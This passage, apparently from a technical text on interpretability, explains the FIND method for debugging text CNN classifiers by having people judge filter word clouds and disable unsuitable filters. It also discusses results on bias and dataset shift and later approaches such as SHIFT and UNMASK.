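Researchers working on image networks have gone further in studying units that respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists studies of single filters among the field's early attempts and questions whether individual units are the natural parts of a network. The Yelp filter that responds to both "was super intriguing" and "go wrong when" lends some support to this doubt. *MonoQPM* (2026) lists clustering activations as one of three main ways to separate the concepts within a unit.

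*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits such a unit in an image network into several, each of which responds to only one of the concepts. Applied to the Yelp filter, this method would produce two copies, one responding only to n-grams from the larger cluster and the other only to those from the smaller, so the "go wrong" pattern would have its own unit. The higher of the two copies' scores would equal the original pooled value whenever the original filter's highest-scoring n-gram belongs to either cluster.

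## Using a summary of the model to repair it: the FIND experiments

A summary of a filter implies something about texts that nobody has read yet. One way to check it is to change the classifier based on the summary and see whether the classifier improves. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) did this with text CNNs in *FIND* (Feature Investigation and Disabling). They showed people a word cloud for each filter, asked which category it suited, disabled the unsuitable filters and retrained the output layer.

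### A word cloud for each filter

Each network had 30 filters (ten each of widths two, three and four) and a single output layer. The word vectors had 300 entries and stayed fixed. The team padded or cut every text to 150 words. For each task, they trained three networks from different random starting points and averaged the results.

A filter's word cloud shows the n-grams that the filter selected from the training texts, with higher-scoring n-grams in larger type. The team finds these n-grams by propagating relevance back from the filter's pooled value instead of the category score. In a text CNN, this directly identifies the selected n-gram.

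In the five-word example, "great plot and excellent cast" adds only "excellent" to the filter's cloud. A training text whose only praise is "great" adds "great" in smaller type. Someone who saw the cloud could predict that, without this filter, the classifier would label every text negative.

To switch filters off, the team adds a mask Q to the output layer:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

Here f is the list of 30 pooled values, W holds the output weights, b holds the biases, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Q starts as all ones, and setting its column j to zero disconnects filter j from every category. The team then froze the filters and retrained the remaining output weights on the original training data.

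### Can people tell which filters matter?

In the first experiment, the team used very small training sets so that the filters would differ in quality. One set had 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp, and the other had 100 Amazon reviews of four types of product. Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each cloud. For Yelp, an answer scored between −2 and 2, depending on how well it matched the category that the output weights favoured. The team sorted the filters by average score into three groups of ten and switched off one or two groups at a time.

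| Filters switched off | Accuracy, Yelp | Accuracy, Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 82.5% |
| Best-rated ten | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| Middle ten | 69.5% | 77.9% |
| Worst-rated ten | 74.2% | 81.7% |
| Best and middle | 57.0% | 53.6% |
| Best and worst | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| Middle and worst | 69.4% | 75.0% |

When the team removed one group of filters at a time, accuracy fell more for higher-rated groups on both tasks. The gain from removing the worst-rated Yelp filters is less certain, because accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across the three networks. On the Amazon reviews, removing the worst-rated filters alone lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Removing the best-rated filters alone lowered it by 8.7 points, but removing both groups lowered it by 18.7. So a filter whose word cloud looks useless can still matter once other filters are gone.

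The same experiment gave poor results for recurrent networks. On Yelp, removing the middle-rated features lowered accuracy from 79.4 to 77.6 per cent, while removing the best-rated ones lowered it only to 79.1. The team suspects that the word clouds described these features inaccurately. This makes the CNN result more convincing, since the test evidently doesn't succeed with just any word cloud.

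Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not compare people's ratings with a ranking computed from the network. The bank's formula, which multiplies a filter's output weight by how much its pooled value varies, might predict the losses as well as the ratings do. But it can't be used to determine whether the classifier should be relying on a filter.

### Surgeons, nurses and abusive tweets

In the second experiment, the networks classified biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. Because of the gender imbalance in both occupations, such classifiers often mistake female surgeons for nurses and male nurses for surgeons. The team measured this with the false positive equality difference,

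FPED = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|.

FPR is the share of surgeons whom the network labels as nurses, and FPR_t is the same share among biographies that contain words for gender t, such as "he" or "daughter". FPED adds up the distances between FPR and each FPR_t. If the share is 10 per cent overall, 5 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women, FPED is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. FNED is the same measure for nurses labelled as surgeons. A network that labelled everyone a nurse would score 0 on both, so the two measures mean little without the network's accuracy.

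The workers chose between "surgeon", "nurse" and "it could be either". The team switched off a filter if most workers did not choose the category its output weights favoured. In a second task, the networks classified tweets as abusive or not. Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on this dataset tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive.

| Task and who chose the filters | Filters off | FPED | FNED | Accuracy |
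|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original network | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 95.1% |
| Biographies, ten workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 93.5% |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 93.4% |
| Tweets, original network | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 82.1% |
| Tweets, ten workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 80.8% |
| Tweets, one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 79.1% |

The instructions told the workers not to treat gender words as evidence for a category. They still approved filters with n-grams such as "she supervises nursing students", presumably because these are about nursing. The team then gave one annotator a more precise rule, which was to switch off every filter whose prominent n-grams contained gender words. The number of filters hardly changed for the biographies, but both measures of bias fell further than they had with the ten workers' votes.

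The workers' choices made the bias worse on the tweets, and also when the team tested the same networks on comments from Wikipedia talk pages. Many of the remaining filters detected n-grams that were both abusive and about women, and retraining may have given these filters more weight, though the team didn't test this explanation. The annotator's rule removed 18 of the 30 filters and reduced the bias on the tweets slightly, by about as much as the standard deviation across the networks. The F1 score for abusive tweets fell from 0.682 to 0.614. The team devised the rule after seeing the clouds and the first results, so its success needs confirming on new data.

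### Texts from another source

The third experiment tested whether switching off filters helps when the texts to classify differ from the training texts. The team trained networks on 863 newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity and tested them on other posts and on the 1,819 web pages Ribeiro and colleagues had used. They switched off about 14 of the 30 filters based on the workers' answers. Macro F1, which gives both categories equal weight, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages.

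The word clouds for atheism had prominently featured names such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider". These names help identify the right newsgroup, which may be why accuracy on the posts fell, but they are useless on other websites.

The effect was much smaller for networks trained on 3,000 reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. Based on the workers' answers, six filters were switched off, including one that responded to "my … year old", a phrase common in positive reviews. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on the same kind of review, but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products. There was little to repair because most of the filters already detected praise or criticism that applies to any product.

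Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, survey 15 studies in which people used explanations to correct language classifiers. They conclude that FIND works better on serious faults than on less obvious ones. Their example of a serious fault is gender bias in detecting abusive language, but the workers made that bias worse. The names in the newsgroup posts are a better example.

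### Why a repair is a stricter test than a word list

Someone can find a list of words convincing and never discover that it misdescribes the classifier. FIND can expose a wrong description because people use the word clouds to judge which filters to remove, and the classifier is then tested without those filters. The clouds come from the training texts, but the test results come from thousands of other texts whose n-grams nobody has inspected. If the clouds contained no information about the filters, removing the ten worst-rated filters would harm performance as much as removing the ten best-rated.

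A text CNN allows a more precise test. Before retraining, switching off filter j changes the score of category k by exactly −W_kj · f_j. The texts that change category should therefore contain phrases like those in the filter's word cloud, and one could count how often they do. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report only overall results, which can obscure the mistake of switching off a useful filter because the remaining filters may compensate for its loss after retraining.

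A repair also tests both whether the word cloud describes the filter correctly and whether the person knows what the task requires. On the tweets, people seem not to have known what the task required, since the clouds did show the gender words. Even when a repair succeeds, the cloud may have been incomplete, because people needed it only for a yes-or-no decision.

The bias and dataset-shift experiments would be stronger if the team had also switched off the same number of filters at random for comparison. The biographies experiment comes closest to such a comparison, because switching off two different selections of about 12 filters had clearly different effects.

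### Machine time and human time

Building the word clouds takes one model evaluation per training text. For the largest training set, 10,144 tweets, this is about as many evaluations as two LIME explanations require. Retraining takes less computation, because it adjusts at most 60 weights and two biases, and a program can store the pooled values instead of running the filters again.

FIND mainly requires human time. If r people judge each of d filters and every judgement takes t seconds, the total is d · r · t seconds. The paper gives no times, so the table assumes 30 seconds per judgement.

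| Network | Features to judge | Hours, one person | Hours, ten people in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN in the FIND experiments | 30 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Kim's CNN | 300 | 2.5 | 25 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 6.4 | 64 |
| Newsgroup CNN of Arras and colleagues | 800 | 6.7 | 67 |

Human time grows in proportion to the number of filters and doesn't depend on the number of texts. With local explanations, the reverse is true. One person would need 85 hours to read an explanation for every training tweet, at 30 seconds each. In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list this effort as a limitation of local explanations. They also warn of "local decision pitfalls", where corrections that each improve a single prediction make the classifier worse overall.

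Retraining the filters makes all the judgements obsolete. Judging filters one at a time also misses how they work together, which mattered for the Amazon reviews. Covering every pair would take 435 judgements for 30 filters and 44,850 for 300. It would be more practical to rank the filters with the bank's formula first and show people only those that noticeably affect the score.

### What a word cloud hides

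The clouds keep the order of words within an n-gram but omit the words around it, so "go wrong when" would appear without the "can't" that came before it. Phrases that a filter scores low, such as "is not good", don't appear in its cloud unless nothing else in some text scores higher. A reader therefore can't see how the filter handles negation.

The clouds also don't show which word in an n-gram is responsible for its score. "She supervises nursing students" may win because of "she", because of "nursing", or because of both. Slot activations would answer this. The effect of replacing "he" with "she" in slot m of filter j is

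(w_she − w_he) · f_j^m.

The 30 filters have 90 slots in total, so checking all of them takes 90 dot products and no human time. The check could have flagged gender-sensitive filters that the workers approved.

A filter that detects both a useful and a harmful pattern is harder to repair, because the mask removes either both or neither. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining FIND with representations that separate patterns. They also warn that the clouds can expose sensitive content from the training texts. They have published the clouds for all six training sets, so others can repeat the judgements.

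### Later ways to edit a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues tested a closely related method, SHIFT, on the same biographies. Their classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small transformer. Hardly any of the transformer's neurons were interpretable, so the team used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal values in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

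The training texts were biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The team first computed which features contributed to the classifier's accuracy. This left 67 to read. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession and switched them off. The table shows the results on texts with equal numbers of men and women in both professions:

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for worst group |
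|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced texts | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT almost removed the classifier's dependence on gender, even though the team retrained it on texts in which gender still predicted the label. Selecting features before anyone reads them also limits the human work. However, training the autoencoders takes a lot of computation. The researchers also made the judgements themselves and knew which fault to look for, while FIND's workers had less information to guide them.

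Later studies automated the judgements. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model or a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal. *SAEBench* (2025) made this a benchmark that measures how far a repair closes the accuracy gap to a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. By this measure, SHIFT closed 86 per cent of the gap before retraining. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also chose features by probe scores, while *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chose them by their measured effect on gender predictions.

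Choosing features automatically saves people time, but a probe for gender needs gender labels, so someone must already suspect the fault. People reading FIND's word clouds could notice the names in the atheism posts without looking for them. Choosing features with a probe also doesn't test whether a person can understand them.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses neither human judges nor labels for the unwanted signal. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns as executable rules, such as whether a text contains "never". The program keeps the rules that predict a category in statistical tests. A language model then edits texts so that a rule no longer applies but the meaning stays the same, and the program measures how the classifier's probabilities change. It uses the rules that pass this test to divide the training texts into balanced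 groups, then retrains the classifier's last layer on those groups.

The method confirmed nine of ten rules for a BERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and six for a RoBERTa classifier. Retraining raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test set designed to expose classifiers that rely too much on words shared by the two sentences. For sentiment classification, the method confirmed no rules, and retraining with the unconfirmed rules did not help.

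Unlike FIND, UNMASK checks on individual texts whether the classifier uses a pattern before trying to repair the classifier. But it can only find patterns that the language model proposes. FIND starts from the n-grams that the filters selected, so its word clouds can reveal a pattern that nobody proposed.
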